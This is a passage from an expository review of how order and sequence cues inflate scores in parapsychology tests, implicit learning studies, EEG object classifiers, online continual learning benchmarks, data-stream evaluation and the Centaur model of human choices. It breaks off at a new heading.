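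Sheldrake then made 24 lists, 12 of which were copies of the other 12 with "look" and "don't look" swapped. Both answers are therefore equally common at each position across the whole set. But swapping the answers leaves a list's alternations in place, so it can't remove a surplus of them. If each list also had exactly ten trials of each kind, a subject given feedback could count them, as in the card test, and expect to get 12.34 out of 20 right.

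Sheldrake's criticisms of the Middlesex study are partly fair. Colwell's team never showed that their volunteers had used the pattern. The team could have checked whether correct guesses were more common after two trials of the same kind, when a change was especially likely. They also changed the looker along with the kind of list, using Schröder in the first experiment and Sladen in the second. Sheldrake suggests that Sladen expected no effect and may have stared less effectively. That explanation assumes that staring works, but the team could have ruled it out by having each looker use both kinds of list.

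In *Rapidly Measuring the Speed of Unconscious Learning*, Dienes, Baddeley and Jansari asked people to predict a two-choice sequence for ten minutes. They then used the predictions to estimate how strongly each guess depended on what had happened one trial earlier, two trials earlier and so on. Applying the same analysis to the staring data would provide the missing check by showing whether the volunteers' guesses came to follow the previous answers.

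Sheldrake's strongest evidence comes from tests in which a sequence cue should not have helped. In more than 5,000 trials, the lookers tossed a coin before each one. More than 10,000 others used the prepared lists but without feedback. Both sets scored above chance. Sheldrake also compared blindfolded boys at a London school with and without feedback. They were right on 59.8% of staring trials with feedback and 60.2% without, and on 53.6% of all trials with feedback and 54.9% without.

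Marks argues that lists resembling people's guessing habits can push scores above or below chance even without feedback. This is true of a single list, but Sheldrake paired each list with its inverse, which largely cancels the effect. Whatever 20 guesses a subject makes, the hits on a list and the hits on its inverse add up to 20. Subjects without information would therefore average 50% if the lookers used both lists of each pair equally often.

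Even when the sequence is random, guessing habits can make a lucky result look more significant than it is. Diaconis describes a radio experiment in which listeners posted their guesses at a random sequence of playing cards. The result looked highly significant under a test that assumed listeners guessed at random and independently of one another. But people's guesses follow similar patterns, so when a sequence happens to match those patterns, many people score well together.

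An order cue therefore can't account for Sheldrake's average scores in the coin-toss trials, and it is a poor explanation for his scores in the trials without feedback. Ordinary cues and mistakes remain possible. In the London tests, the looker was a boy who sat one or two metres behind the subject, knew the right answer and wrote down the subject's guess. Sheldrake accepts that these tests don't rule out cues from sound, but he reports positive results from others in which a closed window separated the pair. Colwell also suggested that in loosely controlled tests, small signals from the looker might tell subjects whether they had been right, giving them feedback even in trials meant to have none.

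The Middlesex volunteers had no success without feedback. Those first three lists total 720 trials, so a true rate of 55% would be about 2.7 standard errors above chance. This test was better controlled than the school tests, but much smaller. Unnoticed sounds and recording errors seem more likely to explain Sheldrake's remaining effect than a sense that, as he acknowledges, would depend on causes "at present unknown to science".

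### Learning an order without noticing

Colwell's explanation requires people to learn a pattern they may not be able to describe, which psychologists call implicit learning. Wilson and Hamlin ran card-guessing experiments to test whether implicit learning could pass for ESP, and the results were mixed. Wilson concludes in *Implicit Learning and Parapsychology* that people who predicted the cards successfully were probably using simple rules of thumb rather than learning the sequence itself. These rules stopped working when the experimenters made the sequences more complex. Some evidence suggested that correct guesses were faster than wrong ones, which might mean that people had detected part of the pattern but could not use it in their choices.

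Related experiments in the same project tested cues other than order. People unknowingly used the size of a card when it was associated with a particular answer, but they did not use the speed at which an actor dealt the cards. Participants who saw clips with no planted cue also scored above chance. They seem to have been reading the actor's body language, because the effect vanished when the experimenters removed the actor.

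Stronger evidence that people pick up an order comes from serial reaction time tasks, in which people respond to a stream of signals as fast as they can. If they respond faster when the signals follow a pattern, they have learned something about it. In *Unconsciously learning task-irrelevant perceptual sequences* (Guo, Jiang and colleagues, 2013), 20 people pressed one key for the letter F and another for J. The letters came in random order, but in most blocks their colours, which did not help anyone choose the key, followed a fixed cycle such as red, blue, green, yellow.

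People responded in 342 milliseconds on average when the colours followed the cycle and 346 when they did not. The experimenters then asked them to predict the next letter's colour, and their predictions were right 48% of the time, compared with 26% for people who had not done the task. Even when they said they were only guessing, they were right 45% of the time. Chance would be 25% with four colours, but Guo and colleagues used a stricter 33%, because no colour ever came twice in a row, even in the random blocks, and someone who had noticed only that could rule out one of the four.

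In a second experiment, 16 participants had to tell two spoken Chinese syllables apart. They responded 16 milliseconds faster when the tones, the pitch patterns that distinguish Chinese words, followed a cycle of five, and they predicted the next tone correctly 44% of the time. In both experiments, people learned the order even though doing so earned them no reward. They would have more reason to learn it in a test with feedback, where learning the order does raise the score.

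These tasks can contain accidental patterns of their own. Yeates, Jones and colleagues (2013), in *Implicit Learning*, found one in their earlier experiment. Thirty-two people had pressed a left or right key when a circle lit up on that side. Just before each circle lit up, a central square showed a colour. One colour was followed by the right-hand circle 80% of the time and another by the left-hand circle 80% of the time, while the rest did not predict the side. People were fastest when a predictive colour was followed by its usual side and slowest when it was followed by the other side. They could not say which colours were predictive, so this looked like implicit learning of the colours.

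The experimenters had also banned any colour from appearing twice in a row, to make the predictive colours less noticeable. After the colour that predicts "right", the next colour must therefore be one of the three others in the block. Two of them lead to the right half the time and the third only 20% of the time, so the chance of another right-hand circle is (0.5 + 0.5 + 0.2)/3, or 40%. If the last circle was on the right, as it usually was, the next one will probably be on the left. People who expected the sides to alternate would be faster on the same trials that seemed to show colour learning.

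Yeates and colleagues could test this because the experiment had included control blocks. Each control block repeated the left-right order of a neighbouring block but used colours that predicted nothing. They gave every control trial the label of the matching trial in the neighbouring block and compared the response times. The same differences appeared even without predictive colours, so the accidental alternation could explain most or all of the original result.

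Yeates and colleagues then ran a new experiment with 16 people and more training, in which the circles took on the colour of the square. People were again faster and more accurate when a predictive colour led to its usual side. But the evidence that this experiment avoided the old problem is weaker than it might be, because their report contradicts itself on whether colours could now repeat, and they dropped the control blocks that had revealed the problem the first time. In the last five blocks, where every colour led to each side equally often, the differences between the trial types were no longer statistically significant overall.

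## A brain-signal classifier trained on images shown in blocks

In a 2017 study that Li and colleagues later re-examined, Spampinato and colleagues reported that a neural network could identify which of 40 kinds of object a person was looking at from about half a second of EEG. It was right 82.9% of the time, where guessing would score 2.5%. The best earlier result they cited was 29%, with at most 12 kinds. Because the images were shown in blocks, the network could use slow drift in the recordings, and unlike people who exploit the order of a card deck, it did not need feedback. Researchers have argued ever since about how much of the accuracy came from the order of the images.

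### How the study worked

The brain's response to an image lasts a few hundred milliseconds, and other electrical activity largely hides it in an EEG recording. The recording also drifts, partly because of slow electrical changes in the skin.

Six people each saw 2,000 photographs, 50 from each of 40 classes. All 50 photographs of a class appeared in a row, for half a second each, followed by a blank screen for ten seconds before the next class. The series took about 1,400 seconds, split into four sessions of ten classes. Throughout, 128 electrodes each recorded brain signals 1,000 times a second.

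Spampinato's team used 80% of the images for training, 10% for choosing settings and 10% for the final test. They split the images within each block, so about 40 of the 50 went into training and about five into the test. If they assigned the images at random, about 96% of test images came directly before or after a training image of the same class.

Block designs are common in neuroscience, but Li and colleagues note that researchers normally spread each condition over several blocks or mix the trials. Here each person saw each class in only one block, so no analysis of that person's data alone could separate the effect of the class from the effect of when it was shown.

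### Separating the image from the time

Li and colleagues began with the published data. In the first version of their paper, *Training on the test set?* (Li, Johansen and colleagues, 2018), the original type of network scored 93.7% with the code Spampinato's team had released. A support vector machine, an older method that treats each recording as a plain list of numbers, scored 94.0%, so the high accuracy did not depend on the design of the network.

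They then cut each recording to a single time sample, picked at random from the half second. One sample is one number per electrode, so it can't show how a response unfolds. The original network still scored 92.9%. A simple two-layer network improved from 49.0% with 440 samples to 92.1% with one. The classifiers were using something present at almost any moment of a trial. That fits a slow drift, but it could also fit a real effect of the images. Someone who sees 50 pandas in a row might enter a lasting state related to pandas, and a single sample might be enough to detect it.

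An interleaved design breaks the link between class and time. Li and colleagues recorded six new people watching the same 2,000 images, once in blocks and once in mixed order. Both versions had the same timing, with 40 groups of 50 images and a ten-second blank after each group. *Confounds in the Data*, a later paper by Ahmed, Wilbur and colleagues, lists the results for each person. The support vector machine scored at least 99.9% for all six people when the images were in blocks, but between 2.5% and 3.6% when they were mixed. The other classifiers also fell to chance or very near it, and the same thing happened with film clips showing 12 kinds of action.

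The block score may have come from when the images were shown, or mixing the images may have made real responses harder to detect. Li and colleagues therefore kept the mixed recordings and changed only the labels. They gave each consecutive group of 50 images its own label, although each group contained many kinds of object. They again trained and tested on images from the same groups. The support vector machine now scored at least 99.8% for every person.

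Relabelling by block measures how accurate a classifier can be from timing alone. Because the new labels are unrelated to the pictures, the test serves the same purpose as a blind predictor, even though the classifier still receives the full recording. In these recordings, timing alone could account for almost all of the accuracy, so the near-perfect scores in the block design gave no evidence that the classifiers had detected a response to the objects.

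### What filtering removes

The 2017 paper described a filter that kept only activity between 14 and 71 cycles per second (Hz), which would have removed the slow drift. Li and colleagues found no sign of this filtering in the published data, and the original team told them by email that the description was a misprint. When Li and colleagues ran the original code on the original data after removing everything below 14 Hz, accuracy fell from about 93% to 32.4%. With cut-offs of 10 and 5 Hz, it was just under 30%.

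Slow activity therefore accounted for about 60 of the 93 points. The remaining 32% is well above chance, but it may not reflect the images either. Filtering removes slow changes in voltage but not slow changes in the strength of fast activity, which can occur, for example, as a person tires or tenses the jaw.

The relabelled recordings show that a time cue can survive the filter. After filtering, a small convolutional network, which looks for short patterns in each electrode's signal, still predicted the arbitrary labels correctly 53.3% of the time on average, about as often as it predicted the true classes in the filtered block recordings (53.4%). Accuracy on the arbitrary labels varied widely between people, from 19.2% to 84.1%.

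### Holding out whole blocks

Keeping whole blocks out of training would test the original result directly, but each person's panda recordings all came from one block, so removing it would leave no panda recordings from that person to train on. Li and colleagues therefore trained classifiers on five people and tested them on the sixth, repeating this for each person. No classifier scored above 4.2%.

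This test changes both the block and the person. EEG varies a great deal between people, so even if everyone's EEG contained a response to pandas, a classifier trained on some people might not detect it in others. The result shows that the original accuracy did not extend to new people, but it can't show what produced that accuracy.

The new recordings allowed a cleaner comparison. Five of the people watched the block version twice with the classes in the same order, and one of them, subject 6, watched it a third time in a different order. Li and colleagues could then train on one run and test on another from the same person. These are the results for subject 6 without filtering:

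| Training and test recordings | Original network | Nearest neighbours | Support vector machine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same run, same blocks | 70.1% | 97.2% | 99.9% |
| Runs 1 and 2, same class order | 27.9% | 32.9% | 27.7% |
| Runs 1 and 3, different order | 2.9% | 6.7% | 3.3% |
| Runs 2 and 3, different order | 3.7% | 6.3% | 2.7% |

The nearest-neighbour method gives a recording the most common label among the most similar training recordings. All four rows use the same person, the same pictures and a block design. Moving to another run removed most of the accuracy, and changing the class order removed nearly all the rest. The accuracy that remained between runs 1 and 2 must therefore have come mostly from the time since the start of the run, which suggests that the signal drifted in a similar way in each run.

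The 6.7% and 6.3% are statistically above chance, so a weak response to the images may remain. But both figures come from one person, and the carry-over between runs in the same order differed greatly between people. For the nearest-neighbour method, it ranged from 2.5% (chance) to 42.3%.

According to Ahmed and colleagues, Cudlenco and colleagues recorded two sessions from the same person and used one for training and the other for testing, but showed the classes in the same order both times. No test recording shares a block with a training recording, yet the time since the start of the session still predicts the class. Holding out blocks repairs the block design only if the class order also changes, which is why experimenters combine it with counterbalancing.

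### The reply

Palazzo, Spampinato and colleagues (2020), in *Correct block-design experiments mitigate temporal correlation bias in EEG classification*, agree that the 2017 study used unfiltered data by mistake and that drift inflated its accuracy, but they deny that drift explains all of that accuracy. They also object to the title of the first version of Li's paper, which included the phrase "training on the test set", a serious accusation in machine learning. The published version has a different title and no longer uses the phrase.

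They first point to the accuracy that remains after filtering. Using only activity between 55 and 95 Hz, the original network scored 21.8% on the original data, and their newer network, EEG-ChannelNet, scored 48.8%. They argue that activity this fast is unlikely to carry a slow trend, and that earlier research links it to attention and perception.

They also tested for drift directly, using the ten-second blank screens between classes. If a classifier relies on when a signal was recorded, it should label a blank period as the class just before or just after it. With two acceptable answers out of 40, chance is 5%. Four networks trained on the image trials gave one of those answers between 3.8% and 9.1% of the time.

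They then repeated the relabelling test. Six people saw 25 images per class in mixed order, in groups of 50, during one session of about eleven and a half minutes. The four networks scored between 2.1% and 3.0% with the true classes, which is chance, and between 5.1% and 11.4% with one label per group, far below the scores in Li's recordings. Palazzo and colleagues subtracted 2.5% for chance and put the inflation at no more than nine points. It may be smaller, because a thousand images make only 20 groups of 50, so there should be 20 labels and chance should be 5%. The largest excess would then be about six points.

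Palazzo and colleagues attribute the much greater drift in Li's recordings to their length. Li's subjects watched for more than 23 minutes, including blank screens, with no reported break. The original subjects rested between sessions of nearly six minutes, or about four without the blank screens. Attention to a dull task can fade within about eight minutes, and a daydreaming subject may produce little response to the pictures, which leaves drift as the main signal. The original team also tracked its subjects' eyes, which Li and colleagues did not report doing.

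Palazzo and colleagues also give reasons to distrust the interleaved test. Brain responses to an object can last more than half a second, so when images follow each other without a pause, the response to one overlaps with the response to the next. A person who sees 50 pandas in a row will also notice that the pictures show pandas, but may pay little attention to the class of each picture in a mixed series. In their view, chance accuracy with mixed images shows that the design suppressed the responses, and is weak evidence of what a block design can detect.

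Their last objection is that Li and colleagues analysed each new subject separately, while the original study pooled data from all six people. Drift differs from person to person, so a network trained on the pooled data should be less able to use drift and should rely more on responses that people share.

### What the reply leaves open

The original study used short sessions, breaks and pooled data, but these precautions did not stop the network from using drift in the unfiltered recordings, which inflated its score. They could matter only for the smaller amount of time information left after filtering.

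Breaks can even add a cue, because a classifier may learn to recognise the session if the signal changes when a person rests. Each session contained ten of the 40 classes, so knowing the session would raise the accuracy of random guessing from 2.5% to 10%.

Pooling is not a reliable protection either. Palazzo and colleagues themselves cite research in which EEG identified individuals with at least 95% accuracy. A flexible network could therefore recognise the person and learn a separate clock for each one. Their own results, with activity between 14 and 70 Hz, are mixed:

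| Network | True classes, blocks: separate people | True classes, blocks: pooled | Group labels, mixed images: separate people | Group labels, mixed images: pooled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original network | 12.2% | 18.8% | 5.4% | 6.9% |
| EEGNet | 18.7% | 22.3% | 9.1% | 7.4% |
| SyncNet | 22.4% | 22.4% | 10.7% | 9.9% |
| EEG-ChannelNet | 22.0% | 40.5% | 8.9% | 15.8% |
| Li's convolutional network | 33.5% | 26.9% | 19.6% | 15.5% |

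Pooling lowered the score on the meaningless labels for three networks and raised it for two. The larger rise was for EEG-ChannelNet, the network that produced the 48.8%. Two of the pooled scores also exceed the 11.4% maximum reported for the other frequency bands. However, EEG-ChannelNet scored much higher on the true classes (40.5%) than on the group labels (15.8%). This difference would be good evidence of a response to the images if the two sets of recordings contained equally strong time cues, but they may not, because they came from different sessions with different breaks and numbers of images.

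The evidence on session length has a similar weakness. Palazzo and colleagues list how far above chance Li's network scored in four experiments lasting about 4, 11, 23 and 28 minutes. The margin rises steadily with length, from 4.4 points to 61.9. However, the two longest experiments come from one laboratory and the two shortest from another. The shortest is also the blank-screen test, in which the network had to classify a kind of recording it had not seen in training.

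That difference limits the blank-screen test in general. EEG changes when pictures stop appearing, and a network may mislabel a blank period for that reason even if it relies on drift during the picture trials. The test images also sat among training images from the same 25 seconds, but the blanks lay outside the blocks. The low scores are evidence against a simple clock based on the voltage level, but they don't rule out a cue that works only while pictures are on the screen.

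Most importantly, the reply never holds out whole blocks. The 48.8% comes from the original data split, in which training and test images come from the same 25 seconds. The reply answers the criticism about filtering and shows that relabelling has a weaker effect in other recordings, but it doesn't answer the tests across people or across class orders. The original recordings contain only one block per class, so they can't resolve the question for a single person. New recordings with several blocks per class, in different positions, could resolve it.

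### Later exchanges

Ahmed and colleagues applied some of the missing tests to EEG-ChannelNet in their comment in *IEEE Transactions on Pattern Analysis and Machine Intelligence*. Their version of the network scored 65.0% on the original data with the original division. When they trained it on five people and tested it on the sixth, it scored 2.6%. On the unfiltered recordings of subject 6, it scored 96.5% within a run, 10.0% between runs with the same class order, and 1.9% and 2.9% when the order changed.

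After filtering, EEG-ChannelNet averaged 6.2% on the true classes in the first block recordings of Li's six subjects and 6.5% on the arbitrary labels in their mixed recordings, so it did no better on the real task in those recordings. This doesn't contradict the higher scores in Palazzo's data, and defenders of the original study can still argue that Li's subjects had stopped paying attention.

A much larger interleaved experiment partly addresses that objection. For *Object classification from randomized EEG trials*, Ahmed and colleagues recorded one man looking at 40,000 images, 1,000 from each class, over ten sessions. In a pilot with the original timing, he had found it hard to attend to images shown without a pause between them, which supports one of Palazzo's complaints. So in the main experiment, each image stayed on the screen for two seconds, followed by a one-second blank. The averaged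 EEG showed a clear response when images appeared in all 100 runs, so he was evidently looking at them.

With 20 times as many images per class as before, the best classifier, EEGNet, reached 7.0% accuracy. The difference from the 2.5% chance level is statistically significant, so EEG does contain some information about the class of an object. EEG-ChannelNet scored 2.5%. Accuracy stopped improving after about half the data, which suggests that more recordings of the same kind would not help these classifiers much. A support vector machine distinguished the easiest pair of classes with 70.8% accuracy, but that is the best result among 780 pairs. The runs still lasted 20 minutes each, and all the data came from one person, so the experiment does not show how accurate the classifiers would be with shorter runs or other people.

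The next exchange was about averaging several recordings made while a person looks at images of the same class, which tends to cancel out activity unrelated to the images. In *Still an Ineffective Method With supertrials/ERPs* (2023), the critics Bharadwaj, Wilbur and Siskind used such averages from a large dataset without the block confound. Some methods scored above chance, but EEG-ChannelNet did not. In *Rebuttal to "Comments on 'Decoding Brain Representations by Multimodal Learning'"* (2024), Palazzo, Spampinato and colleagues called the evaluation "ineffective and unfair" and said it lacked support in cognitive neuroscience. Even if they are right about averaging, that would not show that the accuracy in the original block data came from the images.

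### How the cue spread to other studies

Other researchers reused the original recordings, and some used the trained network as a source of supposedly brain-based descriptions of images. Spampinato's team had trained a second system to predict those descriptions from photographs. Li and colleagues replaced the descriptions with random lists of numbers that were similar for images of the same class. A classifier built on the predicted lists scored 95.9% on a new set of photographs, compared with 94.9% without the prediction step. The success of such a system therefore doesn't show that the descriptions contain any information from the brain beyond the image's class.

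Palazzo and colleagues answered that the random lists worked because Li's team had grouped them by class in advance, whereas the network had to find that grouping in the EEG. This is true, but in a block design, grouping the recordings by time also groups them by class. A network that had learned only to detect when a recording was made would still give similar descriptions to all the panda recordings.

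Li and colleagues also reviewed 122 other papers on EEG classification. They judged about a third to be free of the problem and about a third to suffer from it, and could not tell for the rest. About a dozen reused data from carefully planned block experiments but split it in a way that reintroduced the problem. Palazzo and colleagues fairly complain that the survey does not identify the papers in each group, so nobody can check the count. The reuse problem is still plausible, because a design that is safe for comparing averages may be unsafe for training a classifier.

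### Repeated images

Randomizing the image order does not remove every link between training and test recordings. In *Learning Exemplar Representations in Single-Trial EEG Category Decoding*, Kilgallen, Pearlmutter and Siskind studied a dataset in which ten people each saw 72 images 72 times in random order. The images came from six categories, such as human faces and animal bodies. If recordings of the same image appear in both the training and test data, a classifier can learn the response to that image and name its category without learning anything that images in the category have in common.

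They tested for this with meaningless categories, much as Li and colleagues had done with blocks. Each of 12 invented groups contained one image from every real category, so a classifier could not use features shared within a real category, such as faces. Six classifiers scored between 10.7% and 16.7%, where chance was 8.3%. The effect remained in a second dataset with more images per group. With five invented groups of 23 images each, the classifiers scored between 22.1% and 30.6%, where chance was 20%.

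The order here was random and the cue was the picture's identity, so this is not a sequence cue. But it comes from the same kind of faulty split, and a similar control works. All recordings of a picture should go into either training or testing. Palazzo and colleagues followed that rule, and their subjects saw each image only once in the block experiment, so repeated images can't explain their 48.8%. But 12 other studies had classified categories in the 72-image dataset, and according to Kilgallen and colleagues, none of them mentioned the danger.

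## Data streams in which earlier labels predict the next one

Unlike the EEG classifiers, which got no feedback during their tests, models in online continual learning get feedback throughout. Items arrive singly or in small batches, and the model predicts each label, receives the correct one and updates itself before the next items arrive. The aim is a model that adapts as the data change. But if neighbouring items tend to share a label, the label just received is also a good guess for the next item.

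Researchers often measure how well a model keeps up by its online accuracy, the share of items that it labels correctly as they arrive. Let fₜ be the model after it has trained on the first t items, and let xₜ and yₜ be item t and its label. Over n predictions, online accuracy is

A = (1/n) × Σₜ 1[ fₜ(xₜ₊₁) = yₜ₊₁ ]

The bracket counts 1 for a right prediction and 0 for a wrong one. When the model is tested on an item, it has just trained on that item's neighbours. The measure still looks safe from the usual overlap between training and test data, because the model never trains on an item before being tested on it.

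### Photographs in time order

Hammoud and colleagues studied two streams of photographs ordered by time stamp. One has about 460,000 pictures of landmarks from Wikimedia Commons, and repeating the previous label gave the correct answer half the time. The other has 39 million pictures from Flickr, and the model has to identify which of about 700 places each one shows.

Their blind predictor names the most common label among the last K items. They chose K by trying different values on a separate part of the data. The best K was 1 for the landmarks and 10 for the Flickr pictures, where the predictor reached 17% accuracy, compared with 2% for their random baseline. People probably upload several pictures of the same place together, which would explain why such small values of K work.

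They then asked whether a neural network that does see the pictures would also exploit the order. They built one to do so, called OverAdapt, by training only its last layer, using only the newest pictures. It scored about 80% on the landmarks, more than 30 points above the best existing method they tested there, which therefore scored about 50%, no better than the blind predictor. When they tested OverAdapt at the end of the stream on other pictures from the whole period, it correctly labeled only 5% of landmarks and 1% of Flickr pictures.

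OverAdapt had an advantage, because its fixed layers came from training on a much larger set of pictures than the other methods had used. A fairer comparison uses one network, with the same starting weights and all its layers trained, and changes only which pictures it trains on:

| Method | Landmarks: online accuracy | Landmarks: final test | Flickr: online accuracy | Flickr: final test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
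| Network, newest pictures only | 78% | 7% | 24% | 1% |
| Network, random sample of all pictures so far | 34% | 42% | 14% | 18% |
| Blind predictor | 50% | – | 17% | – |

The network that had learned the most about landmarks got the lowest online accuracy, below that of a predictor that used no pictures. A researcher choosing between the two training methods by online accuracy would pick the one whose network forgets almost everything. Earlier work had used the newest-pictures method, so Hammoud and colleagues suspect that some published improvements came from the same effect. Their experiment shows that this could happen, but not how much of any published score is due to the order of the pictures.

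The network trained on the newest pictures also scored 28 points more than the blind predictor on the landmarks, so it must have been using the pictures too. Some of that gain may come from a second short-term cue. Ten photographs of one cathedral by one visitor share the weather and the camera as well as the label, and a network just trained on nine of them could recognise the tenth by those details. Replacing the pictures with blank ones, while keeping the labels in the same order, would show how well the network could score from the labels alone.

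### Testing a little further ahead

Hammoud and colleagues propose near-future accuracy as a replacement. The model trains on the first t items as before, but the tester skips the next S items and scores it on the one after them:

A(S) = (1/n) × Σₜ 1[ fₜ(xₜ₊₁₊ₛ) = yₜ₊₁₊ₛ ]

When S = 0, this is online accuracy. A longer delay weakens the link between the labels, but it also gives the data more time to change, and the test is supposed to measure how well the model performs on current data. They therefore use the shortest delay at which the blind predictor, with K chosen separately for each delay, is about as inaccurate as random guessing. That delay was 256 pictures for the landmarks and 16,384 for Flickr. Both are about a two-thousandth of the stream, so the model is still tested on nearly current data.

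The delay reversed the ranking. On the landmarks, networks trained on the newest pictures lost about 70% of their score, while those trained on random samples of all earlier pictures scored about the same as before and came out well ahead. Among five methods that used such samples or stored all earlier examples, the best on both streams had not been designed for fast adaptation. It scored 38% on the landmarks and 16% on Flickr when it had enough computing time for several updates per batch. With only one update per batch, the best on the landmarks was a simple method, scoring 29%, that compares each new picture with stored ones.

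Hammoud and colleagues conclude that remembering old data and adapting to new data are more compatible than researchers had thought. The supposed conflict came partly from a score that rewarded forgetting. Their conclusion is persuasive for landmarks, since the Eiffel Tower looks much the same from one year to the next. It would be less persuasive for a stream in which old labels become wrong, such as the messages a spam filter sorts after spammers change their methods.

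The delay removes shared labels, weather and cameras together, so one can't tell from the drop in scores which of these the networks had used. This hardly matters for a test of adaptation, because none of the three is knowledge of landmarks.

### Electricity prices

Researchers had encountered the same problem ten years earlier with the New South Wales electricity dataset, where predicting that each label will match the previous one is correct 85% of the time. The dataset covers May 1996 to December 1998 and was the standard test for methods for handling concept drift, a change over time in how the inputs relate to the label. By 2013 it had been used in more than 40 experiments.

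The long runs in the record come partly from how its labels are defined. *Pitfalls in Benchmarking Data Stream Classification and How to Avoid Them* (Bifet, Read and colleagues, 2013) explains that "up" and "down" compare the price with its average over the last 24 hours, not with the price half an hour before. A price that climbs above that average in the morning may stay there for hours, and every half hour in that time gets the label "up".

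Bifet and colleagues collected the accuracies reported for 16 published methods on this record. The methods had the time of day and the demand for electricity as inputs, but only six beat the rule of repeating the last label, which uses neither. One of those six used only part of the data. The lowest accuracy was 68.9%.

A common way to handle drift is to run a change detector, which raises an alarm when the data seem to have changed, and retrain the model on only recent data after each alarm. Žliobaitė showed that on this record even a useless detector looks good. Suppose the detector raises alarms at random, and the model predicts the most common label since the last alarm. With no alarms, the model always predicts "down" and is right 58% of the time. With an alarm after every item, it follows the last-label rule. Accuracy rises between these two points as false alarms become more frequent.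 High accuracy on the record is therefore poor evidence that a detector has found any real change, and the record has no markers of when real changes happened.

Newer work can run into the same difficulty. *Sequential Regression Learning with Randomized Algorithms* (2025) reports an error rate on this record that settles at around 14.6% without sudden jumps, and suggests that the model's ability to adapt may explain the steadiness. But repeating the last label gives almost the same error rate (14.7%), so a model that had learned only to do that could produce a similar figure. A steady error rate clearly below 14.7% would be better evidence of adaptation.

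A tester measuring near-future accuracy here would need to choose carefully how many items to skip. The correlation between labels weakens over a few hours but returns every 48 items, because demand follows a daily cycle. Skipping 47 items would test the model at the same time the next day, when the old label is again a good guess.

### Temporal kappa

Bifet and colleagues proposed a statistic that compares a model with the last-label rule. It is a variant of Cohen's kappa, which corrects accuracy for lucky guesses:

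κ = (p − p_ran) / (1 − p_ran)

Here p is the model's accuracy, and p_ran is the accuracy of random guesses that use each label as often as the model does. Kappa is 1 for a perfect model and 0 for one that does no better than those guesses. The new version replaces p_ran with p_per, the accuracy of repeating the last label:

κ_per = (p − p_per) / (1 − p_per)

Žliobaitė, Bifet and colleagues first called the measure Kappa Plus, then renamed it Kappa-Temporal in a longer paper, *Evaluation methods and decision theory for classification of streaming data with temporal dependence* (2014).

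Žliobaitė's tests on the electricity data provide an example. Ordinary kappa in the table is calculated by assuming that every method except the first predicts "down" 58% of the time, which makes p_ran 0.51.

| Method | Accuracy | Kappa | Temporal kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always "down" | 57.5% | 0 | −1.89 |
| Naive Bayes | 74.2% | 0.47 | −0.76 |
| Repeating the last label | 85.3% | 0.70 | 0 |
| Leveraging Bagging | 88.6% | 0.77 | 0.22 |

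Naive Bayes, a simple statistical classifier, scores reasonably well on ordinary kappa but far below zero on the temporal version. Leveraging Bagging, which combines many decision trees, has a temporal kappa of (0.886 − 0.853)/(1 − 0.853) = 0.22, meaning it made 22% fewer errors than the last-label rule.

The last-label rule is not always the right comparison. Suppose there are two labels, and let r be the chance that the rarer one follows itself. Over a long record, the labels switch from common to rare as often as they switch back, so the rule's accuracy works out as

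p_per = P(common) + P(rare) × (2r − 1)

It beats always naming the common label only if r is more than one half. Bifet, Žliobaitė and their colleagues give both accuracies for several other popular test streams:

| Stream | Always the most common label | Repeating the last label |
|---|---|---|
| Flight delays | 55% | 58% |
| Electricity prices | 58% | 85% |
| Types of forest | 49% | 95% |
| Attacks on a computer network | 56% | 99% |
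| Days with high ozone | 97% | 95% |

The forest data describe squares of land 30 metres wide, listed in geographical order rather than by time, and neighbouring squares usually have the same kind of trees. The network attacks are simulated and come in long bursts, so a method with 98% accuracy on that stream would be worse than the last-label rule.

High-ozone days make up only 3% of their record, and r is 11%. A model that ignores the weather and always predicts a normal day would get a temporal kappa of about (0.97 − 0.95)/(1 − 0.95) = 0.4, which looks like skill, although its ordinary kappa is 0. Žliobaitė and colleagues recommend taking the square root of the product of the two statistics, with any negative value counted as 0. Always predicting a normal day and repeating the last label then both score 0.

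Temporal kappa also corrects only for the strategy of repeating the last label. If the labels strictly alternated, that strategy would always be wrong, p_per would be 0, and a coin-flipping model would get a temporal kappa of 0.5. On the electricity record, a blind predictor that used the daily cycle as well as the last label might do better than 85.3%. Some of Leveraging Bagging's advantage could come from the time of day, which is among its inputs.

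MOA's *temporal dependency in classification* announced that the software, which is widely used to test stream classifiers, now included both the last-label rule and the new statistic. Researchers can therefore make the comparison with little extra work.

### Centaur and the records of psychology experiments

People have habits, so their earlier choices can also help a model predict their next one. *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition* (Binz, Akata and colleagues, 2025) introduced Centaur, a version of the language model Llama 3.1 fine-tuned on transcripts of 160 psychology experiments. The transcripts contain more than 10 million choices by about 60,000 people. Each transcript gives the instructions and then records, for each trial in a person's session, what the person saw, which key they pressed and what happened next.

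Centaur predicts each choice from everything earlier in the transcript, including the person's previous choices. A prediction counts as correct if it matches what the person did, even if the person made a mistake. Someone who keeps pressing the same key, or alternates between keys, is therefore easy to predict without any knowledge of the task.

Binz and colleagues trained Centaur on 90% of the participants and tested it on the rest. They measured loss as the average of −ln(q), where q is the probability the model gave to the choice the person actually made. Centaur's loss was 0.44 (a typical probability of 64% for the actual choice), against 0.58 (56%) for Llama without the extra training and 0.56 (57%) for models psychologists had designed for the particular tasks. Centaur did better than these specialised models in all but one of the experiments compared.

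Xie and Zhu (2025), in *Centaur May Have Learned a Shortcut that Explains Away Psychological Tasks*, argue that much of Centaur's advantage over specialised models comes from the links between successive choices. They separated the task information from the choice history and found that Centaur could beat the specialised models with no task in the prompt. In other tasks, it did worse than those models once they removed the choice history.

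Liu and Ding (2025), in *Can Centaur truly simulate human cognition?*, altered the transcripts of the four tasks on which Centaur had done best. In one version they deleted the instructions and kept the trials. In another they replaced the instructions with a command to answer J every time, whatever else the text contained. In a third they deleted everything except the person's choices.

Centaur still beat the specialised models on all four tasks when the instructions were missing or misleading, and on two when only the choices were left. Liu and Ding conclude that Centaur relies on superficial statistical cues and does not really understand instructions. But it did best on every task with the intact transcript, so it was using some of what they had removed.

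Of the three versions, only the one with just the choices isolates the sequence cue, and it shows that earlier choices alone can be enough for Centaur to beat a specialised model on some tasks. The version without instructions still includes descriptions of each trial. In a task about planting trees, for instance, these give the tree, the choice and the points it earned, and a careful reader could work out the rules from them. The version with the instruction to answer J is a doubtful test because Centaur is meant to predict what a person did, and the transcript below the instruction shows people pressing other keys as well. Even a model that interpreted the instruction perfectly should predict that the next person will ignore it.

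### A wider test

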